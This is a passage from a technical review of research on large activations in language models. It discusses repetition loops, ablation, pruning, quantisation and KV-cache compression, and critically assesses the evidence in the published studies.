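Shrinking the longest vectors lowered scores by an extra 6 points on GSM8K, 7 on MMLU-Pro, 8 on AIME and 30 on GPQA, a pattern that does not match how much mathematics each test contains. The GPQA score also fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so many answers must have been unusable. The models wrote out their reasoning on all four tests, so none of the tests measures recall alone.

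A published example suggests that the intervention damages writing in general. The model must find a sum of money from which one person gets a third, another gets a quarter of the rest, and the last gets the remaining $60. With 271 of 2,048 tokens suppressed at random, the model's text was full of stray words and symbols, but it still reached the correct answer of $120. With 91 tokens with long vectors suppressed, it set up part of the problem and then lapsed into fragments. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a broken chain of reasoning, but a model that could no longer write sentences would produce the same kind of output, and they did not measure fluency separately.

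Shrinking a whole vector is also very different from zeroing its largest entries. RMSNorm cancels the change of scale, so the next block receives the same input. But the block then adds an output of normal size to a hidden state that is ten times smaller, which gives earlier layers' contributions less weight relative to those of later layers. The experiment therefore tests how much the model relies on earlier layers' contributions at certain tokens, not whether large values have a special role.

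Zhang and colleagues then tried to use vector length to improve answers. One method runs a layer again on tokens whose vectors are unusually long. For Qwen3 4B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.00% to 70.00% and on MMLU-Pro from 67.92% to 71.66%, but left GSM8K almost unchanged at about 95.5%, where there was little room to improve. Long vectors may therefore help decide where to add computation, but they would also do so if they marked difficult tokens in general, not just those that are difficult because of reasoning.

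### Meaningless tokens and near-zero activations

Some attempts to improve reasoning have also involved small activations. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of inserting long strings of characters, such as slashes, between a model's general instructions and the question. In six models, average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024.

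They explain the effect through attention. The added tokens take a small share of the attention from the original ones, and because they are all alike, their value vectors add nearly the same vector everywhere. The attention output at each original token becomes

$$\mathbf{o}_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\mathbf{o}_{\text{old}} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and $\mathbf{b}$ is the contribution of the added tokens. In the feed-forward block of the first layer, this change spreads out the values that follow the nonlinear function, so fewer of them are close to zero.

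To test the explanation, Shi, Wan and colleagues produced the same spread without the extra tokens. Their method finds near-zero values after the nonlinear function in the first layer and moves them away from zero by random amounts, keeping their signs. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 43.0% to 45.8% on MATH-500 and from 28.3% to 31.3% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 10.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2025, four more problems out of 30, but stayed at 20.0% on AIME 2024.

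The paper reports little change on tasks it classes as non-reasoning, which would make the effect specific to reasoning. But these tasks include GSM8K, which consists of multi-step mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K improved by 2.4 points, almost as much as MATH-500, while ARC-Easy and HellaSwag each improved by 0.5. If GSM8K is counted as a reasoning task, the contrast in this model becomes clearer, with written mathematics improving more than multiple-choice questions. The difference may still reflect the form of the answer, since a small change has more chances to affect a long solution.

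They also found that digits, operators and conjunctions had more near-zero activations than other tokens in MATH-500, and suggested that models represent these tokens too weakly. The evidence is a correlation, and raising the activations of those tokens alone would test this explanation. The gains from added slashes depend heavily on their number and position, so part of such a small improvement could come from choosing a setting that works well.

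The experiment concerns ordinary activations inside one feed-forward block, not massive activations. If its results hold, they suggest that a model's smallest activations can slightly limit its performance in mathematics. This is compatible with the small drop in Phi-4's GSM8K score at 50% sparsity.

### Comparing the largest and smallest activations fairly

None of these studies clamps the largest and the smallest activations in the same model by matched amounts and scores multi-step reasoning separately from fluency and recall. Matching the number of activations clamped would not be enough, because under the Laplace distribution that roughly describes the intermediate values of Qwen3 8B, removing the largest 0.65% of entries would change the vector by the same distance as removing the smallest 70%.

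A fair test would apply both removals to the same prompts and measure perplexity, factual recall, passkey retrieval and mathematics. Retrieval questions that include the numbers from each mathematics problem would show whether the model could still retrieve them. If it could, and if perplexity and factual recall also held steady, a larger fall in mathematics after removing the largest entries than after the other removal would be evidence that reasoning depends on those entries in particular.

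## Repetition loops in damaged models

Some damaged models repeat themselves. Kim and Hwang saw Gemma 4 repeat phrases up to the length limit when a threshold removed too many of its small activations. A Llama model with a few critical neurons masked answered "What is 2+2?" with a string of slashes. Intact models loop too, some of them in most of their answers, so a loop alone does not show that an ablated model can no longer reason. It is evidence of damage only if the intact model loops less under the same conditions.

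### Counting loops

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Occurrences may overlap, so a repeated phrase of $P$ tokens meets the criterion after $30 + 19P$ tokens. That is 49 tokens for a single repeated token, 220 for a ten-token phrase and 1,930 for a 100-token paragraph. The criterion misses loops of long passages that the length limit cuts off before the 20th occurrence, and answers that keep making the same point in new words.

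How often a model loops depends heavily on the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues gave intact reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 answers per problem and a limit of about 30,000 tokens. The table shows how often four of the models looped at temperature zero.

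| Intact model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

An ablated version of the first model that looped in three-quarters of its answers at temperature zero would be no worse than the original. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest 20 and 13% of its answers to the easiest 20. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

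In other intact models, the rate of looping varies with the model and the kind of text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports repetitive or incoherent text in 6.8% of outputs when models write without the usual chat format. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that Qwen3 4B looped on 21% of prompts for structured output but never on prompts for ordinary prose.

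Different definitions of a loop can give very different counts for the same text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran two loop detectors on the same 400 answers from an intact Qwen3.5 4B. One flagged 181 answers and the other 74. Loop rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and comparing a model before and after damage requires the same prompts, decoding, length limit and detector.

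### How a loop starts and keeps going

Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to steps that a model has not learned well. Suppose that at some point in a solution in the training text, the correct next step follows with probability 0.7 and a restatement of an earlier fact follows with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones splits the 0.7 evenly among all five, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is now the most likely option. Greedy decoding picks it, and may pick it again each time the solution returns to that point.

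One test used a small transformer trained on paths through a branching graph. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases. Choosing one of the five branches at random would have succeeded in 20%. The language model OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on one AIME problem, where it fell into a loop of repeating how a two-letter word is formed. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned from, made progress when it continued from the text just before the loop.

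Ablation might cause loops in the same way, by making the correct next step harder to distinguish from wrong ones while repetition stays easy. This is a conjecture, because these experiments used undamaged models.

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Chen and Wang measured this by putting up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short text into the input of eleven models. If $Q_n$ is the probability of another complete copy after $n$ copies, the probability of at least $m$ more is

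$$Q_n \times Q_{n+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{n+m-1}$$

With a constant probability of 0.9, a loop has a 12% chance of lasting another 20 copies. At 0.99, the chance is 82%.

Top-p sampling, a common decoding rule, can remove the remaining chance of escaping a loop. It keeps the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches a set level, often 0.9, and discards the rest. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.92, it is the only one left, so the program must choose it. Chen and Wang found that under this rule, 71% to 100% of the repeated texts could not escape the loop during the last ten copies. When the program could choose any token, none of the loops was inescapable. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying top-p reduces the probability needed to trap the model from 0.9 to about 0.82.

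This self-reinforcement may come from the training text. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies duplicated passages in training data as a main cause of repetition. In the graph experiment, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had begun to loop, the probability that it would keep looping rose towards 1.

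Changing the first few tokens of a loop can prevent it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found where loops began in text from an intact Llama model, replaced the first two tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. The greedy result is better evidence, because sampling again from the same point might have avoided many loops without deliberately replacing any tokens.

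### Copying heads and repetition neurons

Induction heads are attention heads that help a model copy earlier text. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, such a head can raise the probability of "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. In a loop, the earlier copies give these heads an exact match at every step.

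Some feed-forward neurons also become more active during repetition. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for them in 1,000 repetitive texts written by Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron $n$, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before repetition began, $a_n$, with the average over the first 30 tokens of repetition, $\bar{a}_n$:

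$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

They called the neurons with the largest differences repetition neurons. To test whether these neurons cause repetition or only respond to it, they also set them to zero. Doing this in the middle layers reduced repetitive output.

Ablating the parts that copy text can reduce loops while also damaging the model's ability to follow examples. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten labelled examples and asked whether a new sequence followed a pattern, such as the repeated letters in "XHXH". Zeroing repetition neurons in the middle layers only slightly reduced the share of patterns the model recognised, but zeroing those in the last fifth of the layers cut it by up to 60%. Removing three or more induction heads cut it by about 75% on the letter tasks, and removing larger numbers of them led to broken output.

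Doan and colleagues selected neurons by how much their activations changed when repetition began, not by the size of the activations. Their results show that certain neurons promote repetition, but not that massive activations prevent it.

### Editing one neuron in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops by changing a model's weights. Gemma 4 models often loop when they write long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

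They ranked neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how strongly each affected the probability of the next token in the loop. In E2B, zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 reduced the number of looping outputs from 13 to 4 out of 128. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output weights, so that it subtracted what it had added, reduced the number to zero.

Those 128 outputs came from the prompts and random seeds used to choose the edit. On 96 outputs from other prompts and seeds, the same edit fixed five loops but introduced three new ones. The total fell only from six to four, which could easily be due to chance. The edit also reduced the number of outputs that ended naturally from 90 to 81. Changing a second neuron as well lowered the loops to one, but the model then left more items out of its lists.

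An edit to three neurons in a larger model, E4B, worked better on new outputs, reducing loops from 18 to 2 out of 96. It also did better than random edits of the same size. The 31B model needed changes to 1,062 neurons, so these results do not suggest that all models share one "loop neuron".

Stopping the repetition did not give the models the facts they were missing. With a longer length limit, the two largest models often stopped repeating exact text but kept correcting themselves, rewording the same doubt without settling it. In a similar experiment on Qwen3.5 4B, an edit removed the detected repetition from 111 answers, but 54 of them still ran to the length limit, so the number of loops can fall while many answers remain unfinished.

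### Possible links to large activations

The best-supported link is that repetition leads to large activations. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that when a prompt contains the same token hundreds of times, the later copies develop very large hidden states and attract attention, as the first token of an ordinary text does.

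As described earlier, the first token stands out because the first attention block mixes nothing else into it. In a long run of identical tokens, attention does mix in other tokens, but their value vectors are all the same vector $\mathbf{v}$. If the weights on the run add up to nearly 1, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{v}_j \approx \mathbf{v}\sum_j \alpha_j \approx \mathbf{v}$$

Yona and colleagues prove that as a run of one repeated token grows, the block's output for that token becomes indistinguishable from what it would produce if the token stood alone at the start of a text. A few feed-forward neurons in the next layers then add large values to the repeated tokens. Zeroing these neurons shrank the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated ones, which shows that the same mechanism makes both large.

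The effect took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B, and some tokens never triggered it. When it occurs, the model tends to stop repeating the token and write something unrelated. In one published example, Llama 1 moves from repeating "poem" to a passage about the United States in the 19th century, which then falls into another loop. The experiment shows that repetition can create large activations, but it doesn't show that removing them causes repetition.

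Losing the attention sink may also contribute to repetition loops. Preventing the large values in Llama 3 8B also prevents the sink, so attention moves to other tokens. Some of it might fall on earlier copies of the current phrase and make the model more likely to repeat it, but this is conjecture. The studies that zeroed massive activations measured perplexity and accuracy, not how often the models looped.

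Another conjecture is that removing the last-layer outlier channels that favour common words might make loops of those words less likely, since in most of the models Macocco and colleagues tested, this shifts predictions towards rarer words. They counted how many different tokens each model predicted across 50,000 passages. Zeroing the outlier channels raised the number from 7,504 to 11,116 in Pythia 12B and from 8,034 to 12,030 in Llama 3 8B. When they kept only those channels and zeroed everything else, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens, and almost a third of its predictions were "the".

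Earlier work on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, suggests the opposite. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier channels to how often the input tokens occur in the training text. According to Macocco and colleagues, BERT predicted more common words in that study after the outliers were removed. They suggest that the results may differ because of the type of model and how each study chose its outliers. The BERT study also followed outliers through the middle layers, whereas Macocco and colleagues looked only at the last layer.

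Neither study measured loops, and last-layer outlier channels are not massive activations. Removing Llama 7B's super weight, which greatly reduces the model's massive activation, made "the" more likely. Removing outlier channels usually had the opposite effect in the study by Macocco and colleagues. The effect on word frequency therefore depends on which large values an experimenter removes.

### A demonstration with two prompts

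Repetition loops can easily mislead. In an informal experiment described in the blog post *How Critical Are Outliers in Transformer Models?*, emre570 zeroed large values in a small Gemma model and asked it, "How do I create an array in Python?" The model repeated the question until the output ended. The blogger concluded that outliers are essential to creativity and reasoning.

The post discusses large activations, but the code zeroes every weight and bias with a magnitude above 5. Most weights in a language model's matrices are far smaller than that, so the code probably mainly affected the learned scales in the normalisation steps. Changing those scales affects every token, which is a much broader change than zeroing a few massive activations.

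Even as a test of large weights, the experiment is too small to show much, with only two prompts and 40 new tokens for each. The altered model did not loop on the other prompt, a request for an article about love. By the criterion of Pipis and colleagues, no output of 40 tokens can count as a loop, because even a loop of one repeated token must be at least 49 tokens long.

The comparison also doesn't measure how often the intact model repeats the question. The program sets the random seed once, then runs the intact model followed by the altered one. If the models sampled their tokens, they used different random numbers, and the intact model might have repeated the question on another run. The code also has no control that zeroes a similar number of other weights. This matters because Subramanian and colleagues found that removing large weights can ruin one model and have no effect on another.

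### Loops after pruning and 2-bit quantisation

Models also loop more after damage that does not target large activations. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model by removing either whole layers or parts within layers, then trained it further to repair some of the damage. They asked each version to continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens.

| Model | Repetitive with sampling | Repetitive with greedy decoding |
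|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts within layers removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the rate under both decoding methods. Some of the increase may come from the extra training, which the intact model did not receive.

Pruned reasoning models can also repeat themselves instead of stopping when they already have enough information to answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) has pruned models continue solutions by intact models that already contain enough to identify the correct answer. After 70% pruning, two models that DeepSeek built from Qwen moved from making progress to repeating earlier reasoning at about 8% of steps, compared with at most 2.9% in the intact models. Once the pruned models were repeating themselves, they did so again at the next step about 31% of the time.

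In *ShortOPD* (2026), repetition loops become more common as the number of removed layers increases to 12. Beyond about 13, the text becomes so incoherent that phrases no longer repeat, and the loop rate drops sharply. With 35 or more layers removed, the model repeats a single token every time. A low loop rate after zeroing massive activations could therefore mean either that the model is healthy or that its output is too incoherent for phrases to repeat.

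Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, and two bits allow only four codes. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) compares 2-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3 8B and 32B on nine tests. A model's accuracy tended to fall more on tests where its loop rate rose more, with a correlation of −0.85. The 8B model looped often on PIQA and WinoGrande as well as on mathematics, so the loops were not limited to difficult reasoning.

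Some loops began before the model had found an answer, and others began after it had written one. Alimaskina and colleagues therefore built a program that detects a loop and either accepts an earlier answer or passes the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised the accuracy of the 2-bit Qwen3 8B on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Because the 16-bit model solved some of the problems, the gain does not measure how many the 2-bit model had solved before it looped.

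A damaged model can write longer answers without looping. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) finds that low-bit versions of Qwen3 30B write more, especially on problems that the full-precision model solves, and they may need the extra steps to reach the same answer. Results also depend on the length limit. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised it from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, the 2-bit Qwen3 32B wrote much more but was hardly more accurate, while the 16-bit version improved.

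Two-bit quantisation does not cause loops in every model. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested Ornith 1.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion weights, on 120 programming problems. The pruned version kept 64 of the 256 experts in each layer, with the same 2-bit weights as in the unpruned version.

| Version | Problems solved | Reached length limit | Looping at limit |
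|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, unpruned | 110 | 8 | 0 |
| 2-bit, unpruned | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| 2-bit, pruned | 71 | 44 | 44 |

The loops in this model therefore came from pruning, not from quantisation alone. Jha's result may differ from that of Alimaskina and colleagues because Ornith is much larger or the two studies used different quantisation methods.

Jha also tried to stop the loops by editing four attention heads. Like the one-neuron edit in Gemma 4, this helped only on the problems used to design it. The number solved rose from 71 to 81 on those problems but fell from 74 to 68 on 124 others. A simpler method worked better. With a setting that discourages repeated tokens, the pruned model solved 89 of 130 new problems on its first attempt. It solved 104 when a program stopped looping answers and let it try again, up to three attempts in all. The model could therefore solve at least 15 of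 the problems it first failed.

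## Quantisation and KV-cache compression

Suppose an engineer stores the hidden states at one layer of Llama 2 7B as 8-bit integers, with a single scale for the whole layer. Rounding an activation $x$ to $b$ bits gives

$$\hat{x} = s\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |x|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $s$ is the step between neighbouring levels and the maximum covers every activation at the layer. The largest activation is 2,622, so with eight bits the step is 2,622/127, or about 20.6. Every activation below half a step, about 10.3, becomes zero. The 100th largest activation in this model was 10.6, so only about 100 of some 40,000 activations survive.

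| Activation | Original | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 2,622 | 2,622 |
| 2nd | 1,547 | 1,548 | 1,498 |
| 3rd | 802 | 805 | 749 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 475 | 375 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 165 | 0 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 21 | 0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to eight bits keeps the massive activations to within 1% and loses almost everything else. Rounding to four bits keeps only the four massive activations, which is nearly the reverse of the ablation in which Sun, Chen and colleagues removed those four and kept the rest. If the model fails after such rounding, the likely cause is the loss of the small activations. Such a failure under quantisation would therefore show that small values matter too, rather than that only large values matter.

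*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports large drops in performance even with 8-bit weights and activations. It attributes them to outliers that widen the quantisation range, leaving little precision for most other activations.

Engineers usually round the inputs to matrix multiplications, and RMSNorm has already shrunk many of these. In the earlier worked examples, RMSNorm returned about 55 for the largest entry of a spike token and about 1 for the entries of an ordinary token. If both tokens share one scale, the 8-bit step is 0.43, so the ordinary entries keep coarse values. The 4-bit step is 7.9, so they all round to zero.

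The intermediate vector in the feed-forward block gets no such rescaling before it reaches $W_{\text{down}}$. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) finds token-specific outliers almost exclusively in this vector, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. Those are also the layers where Llama 2 7B adds and cancels its massive activations.

### Finer scales and uneven levels

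A separate scale for each token stops a spike token from spoiling the others. It is also cheap. If $q_{ti}$ is the integer that stands for entry $i$ of token $t$, the output is

$$y_{tj} = \sum_i x_{ti} W_{ij} \approx s_t \sum_i q_{ti} W_{ij}$$

The computer can therefore finish the sum before applying the scale $s_t$. A scale for each channel would have to stay inside the sum, which makes fast integer arithmetic much harder.

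Per-token scales leave large errors in the spike tokens. In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) rounded Llama 2 7B's activations for a 2,048-token text to four bits with per-token scales. Two tokens caused 94.7% of the squared error in the second layer's output. This percentage is a poor measure of how much each token matters to the model, because squared error weights large values so heavily. An error of 5% in an activation of 2,600 adds 16,900 to the total, while setting all 4,096 entries of an ordinary token to zero adds only 164 if each has a magnitude of 0.2.

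Newer formats share a scale among even fewer values. NVFP4, a 4-bit format, gives each group of 16 values its own scale. In the Llama 2 7B example, the four massive activations fall into four different groups, so they can degrade at most 60 other values instead of nearly 40,000.

*Four Over Six* (2025) reports that such formats represent outliers with almost no error, while *OCGQuant* (2026) warns that a few extreme values can still dominate a group's scale. Both can be right because the format can store an outlier accurately while its 15 neighbours lose precision. In *Four Over Six*, simple rounding to NVFP4 lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on four multiple-choice tests from 75.0% to 72.0%, a loss of about 7% of its score above guessing. A model can therefore keep most of its measured ability with 4-bit numbers if the large values do not set the scale for the other values, though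 none of these tests required a long written solution.

The spacing of the levels also matters. Integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point levels are closer together near zero. In the common 8-bit format FP8 E4M3, the largest number is 448 and the relative rounding error stays below about 6% down to 0.016. Scaling 2,622 to 448 turns the median activation of 0.2 into 0.034, which is within that range. FP8 would therefore keep the median activation that was rounded to zero in the 8-bit integer example, still using a single scale.

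### Protecting, rescaling or rotating the outliers

According to Chen, Tian and colleagues, large activations first attracted wide attention because they made 8-bit models fail. LLM.int8, a method from 2022, split each matrix multiplication in two. It kept the outlier channels in 16 bits, rounded the remaining channels to eight, and added the results. This preserves the outliers, but it also makes the other channels more accurate, because the outliers no longer set their rounding scale. We therefore can't tell from the success of LLM.int8 which group the model needed more.

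SmoothQuant, another early method, moves part of the scale from the activations into the weights. If $X$ holds the activations, $W$ the weights and $D$ a diagonal matrix with one positive factor per channel, then

$$XW = (XD^{-1})(DW)$$

Suppose one channel has activations around 60 and weights around 0.02. Dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 gives 6 and 0.2, and the product is unchanged. This works well for an outlier feature, which is large at most tokens. It works less well for massive activations, because the factor that reduces the value at one token also shrinks the channel's ordinary values at all the others.

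Rotation spreads each large entry over many channels. For a rotation matrix $R$,

$$XW = (XR)(R^\top W)$$

A common choice is the Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. It turns a 4,096-channel vector whose only nonzero entry is 2,622 into one whose entries all have magnitude 2,622/64, or about 41. If the original vector has a second nonzero entry of magnitude 1,547, the rotated entries have magnitudes of about 65 in half of the channels and 17 in the other half.

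Whether a hidden state contains massive activations therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it. An engineer can rotate the whole hidden state, fold RMSNorm's learned scale into the next matrix, and adjust the other weights to match. RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, so before any rounding the model gives the same outputs. But the largest activation in the example falls to about 65, too small to count as massive. The model's reasoning must therefore depend on having a long vector in a particular direction, not on a number being huge in a particular channel. The original channels happen to express that direction with two huge numbers.

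Rotation preserves length, so it can't make a spike token's vector resemble those of other tokens. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured this at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. They took the largest entry in each token's vector, then compared the highest of these values with their median.

| Method | Highest token maximum relative to the median | Squared error at 4 bits |
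|---|---|---|
| None | 4,161 times | 54.63 |
| Rotation | 461 times | 7.88 |
| Rotation with fixed prefix tokens | 2.4 times | 0.04 |

### Fixed tokens that hold the massive activations

The last row of the table comes from putting a few fixed tokens before every text. If the prefix for Llama 2 7B contains a full stop, a newline and the model's start marker, all the spike tokens fall in the prefix instead of the user's text. The engineer runs the prefix through the unquantised model once, stores its keys and values in full precision and reuses them for every text.

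The necessary prefix varies between models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B need only the start marker, while Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B need four tokens. Finding the prefix took 12 seconds for Llama 2 7B and required no training. An earlier search method needed about 12 hours for Llama 3 8B.

With 4-bit weights, activations and cache entries, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on five tests was 3.08 points higher with *PrefixQuant* than with SpinQuant, a leading rotation method. Some of that gain may come from fine-tuning the quantised model one block at a time, which PrefixQuant also does.

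The prefix supports the view that massive activations act as constants, and in one respect it is a stricter test than replacing them with their averages. Averaging still let the text determine which tokens spiked, whereas the prefix keeps the spike tokens and their stored keys and values the same for every input. The model computes these keys and values before it receives the input, so they can't contain information about it. The amount of attention that later tokens give to the prefix can still vary, so the gating role described earlier remains possible.

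The five tests show that performance remains useful when the massive activations sit in tokens unrelated to the question, but they do not measure long written reasoning. Models trained to avoid massive activations would not need this workaround, but engineers usually have to compress a model that someone else has already trained.

### Quantisation methods compared by task

Jin and colleagues used quantisation as further evidence that the massive values in queries and keys matter for understanding a prompt. They compared three methods on Llama 3 8B. AWQ gives extra protection to weights it classes as important, SmoothQuant rescales large activations as described above, and GPTQ does not treat massive values specially.

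| Method | GSM8K and AQUA-RAT | Recall of facts about cities, sports and celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Close to the original | Close to the original |
| SmoothQuant | Close to the original | Close to the original |
| GPTQ | About 75% of the original accuracy | Close to the original |

Jin and colleagues conclude that methods that protect massive values preserve the ability to use information in the prompt, while GPTQ loses some of it. This fits their finding that directly disrupting massive values hurt mathematics more than recall. GPTQ did much less damage, leaving the model's GSM8K score at about 58%, three-quarters of the original, whereas direct disruption left it at 4%.

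The comparison is weak evidence about massive values, because GPTQ does not round them. Jin and colleagues list GPTQ and AWQ among the methods that compress only the weights. The model still computes its queries and keys at higher precision, although from slightly altered weights, which also affect every other activation. SmoothQuant's better result could simply reflect additional bits, since it belongs to a group of methods that use eight bits for both weights and activations, while weight-only methods often use four bits for the weights.

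Answer length could also explain this pattern, because small errors build up over a written solution but hardly affect a yes-or-no question about a city. A better test would use the same quantisation method and bit width throughout, protect the massive values in one run and an equally influential set of other values in another, and include short retrieval questions alongside the mathematics.

### What the KV cache stores

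The KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, grows with the length of the text. In Llama 2 7B, each token adds a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each at each of the 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, that takes half a megabyte per token, or about two gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens.

Long reasoning makes the problem worse, because each written step adds to the cache. In *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3 32B with 4-bit weights, which runs out of memory after about 24,000 generated tokens on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Reasoning models routinely write 32,000 tokens on hard problems. Engineers can shrink the cache by deleting some tokens' entries (eviction) or by storing the entries with fewer bits.

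A massive activation does not appear in the KV cache as a massive entry, because RMSNorm first reduces the activation, from 2,622 to about 55, and the key and value matrices then mix all the channels into new vectors. Su and colleagues do, however, mention the cache among the places where massive activations can dominate a shared scale.

The spike token's entries in the cache can be unusually small. Su and Yuan (2025) found in *KVSink* that the queries, keys and values of the two sink tokens in layer 3 of Llama 2 7B were much shorter than those of the other tokens. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw the same in the keys, where the highest per-token maximum was only about 1.5 times the median, while the lowest was less than a ninth of it.

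A short key can still receive most of the attention, because the score also depends on direction. Suppose a query has length 10. A sink key of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query gives a dot product of 10, while an ordinary key of length 10 with a similarity of −0.2 gives −20. Su and Yuan found that sink keys in Llama 2 7B are short and have high similarity to other tokens' queries.

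### Why dropping the first tokens breaks generation

The simplest eviction rule keeps only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158. Adding the first few tokens back returned perplexity to about its level before they were evicted. The first tokens of a long text are rarely relevant to the next word, so the loss of their information can't explain such a large rise in perplexity.

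The softmax gives a better explanation. In the earlier example, a sink token had a score of 2 and 100 other tokens had scores of −4, which gave the sink 80% of the attention and each of the others 0.2%. Without the sink, the weights must still sum to one, so every other token rises to 1%. The ordinary tokens contribute five times as much to the head's output, although their keys and values have not changed. The same happens in many heads and layers at once, and later layers receive inputs unlike any from training.

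Eviction thus disables the constant without changing the massive activation, because the model computed the first token normally but later tokens can no longer attend to it. The collapse shows that the model needs somewhere to put unused attention. Since it affects ordinary text prediction, it is not evidence of a special role in reasoning.

### Eviction during long solutions

Once the sinks are kept, it becomes important which other tokens to keep. According to Mao and colleagues, about 20% of tokens receive 80% of the attention. The standard method keeps the sinks, a window of recent tokens and the most attended tokens in between. Mao and colleagues report that it works well for answering questions about long documents, summarising them and retrieving code.

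Mathematics is a harder test of KV-cache compression. The TriAttention paper compares its own method with SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that recent tokens attend to most, and R-KV, which is designed for reasoning models. The comparison limits the cache to 2,048 tokens on AIME, about a sixteenth of a full 32,000-token solution, and to 512 tokens on MATH-500.

| Test | Full cache | TriAttention | SnapKV | R-KV |
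|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 42.1% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.8% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| MATH-500 | 69.6% | 56.0% | 49.2% | 46.4% |

Mao and colleagues describe SnapKV as keeping the sink tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2025 still fell by half when it was used. Keeping the tokens with massive activations is therefore not enough for long reasoning. They explain that a token that draws no attention during one phase of a solution may be deleted, even if a later phase needs it. For example, an intermediate result from step 3 may be gone when the model needs it in step 20.

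Reasoning appears to suffer more than other tasks here because ordinary tokens are lost. This is not a loss of reasoning ability itself, since a person whose notes disappeared halfway through a calculation would also fail. The comparison with document tasks is informal, because Mao and colleagues do not give scores for both kinds of task at the same budget.

Most of the KV cache can be removed if the important tokens are kept. TriAttention estimates each token's importance from the typical directions of queries and keys before the rotary position encoding is applied, so it doesn't need a record of past attention. With TriAttention limiting the cache to 3,072 tokens, Qwen3 8B matched its full-cache score of 40.8% on AIME 2025 while using less than a tenth of the cache memory.

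### Why keys and values need different treatment

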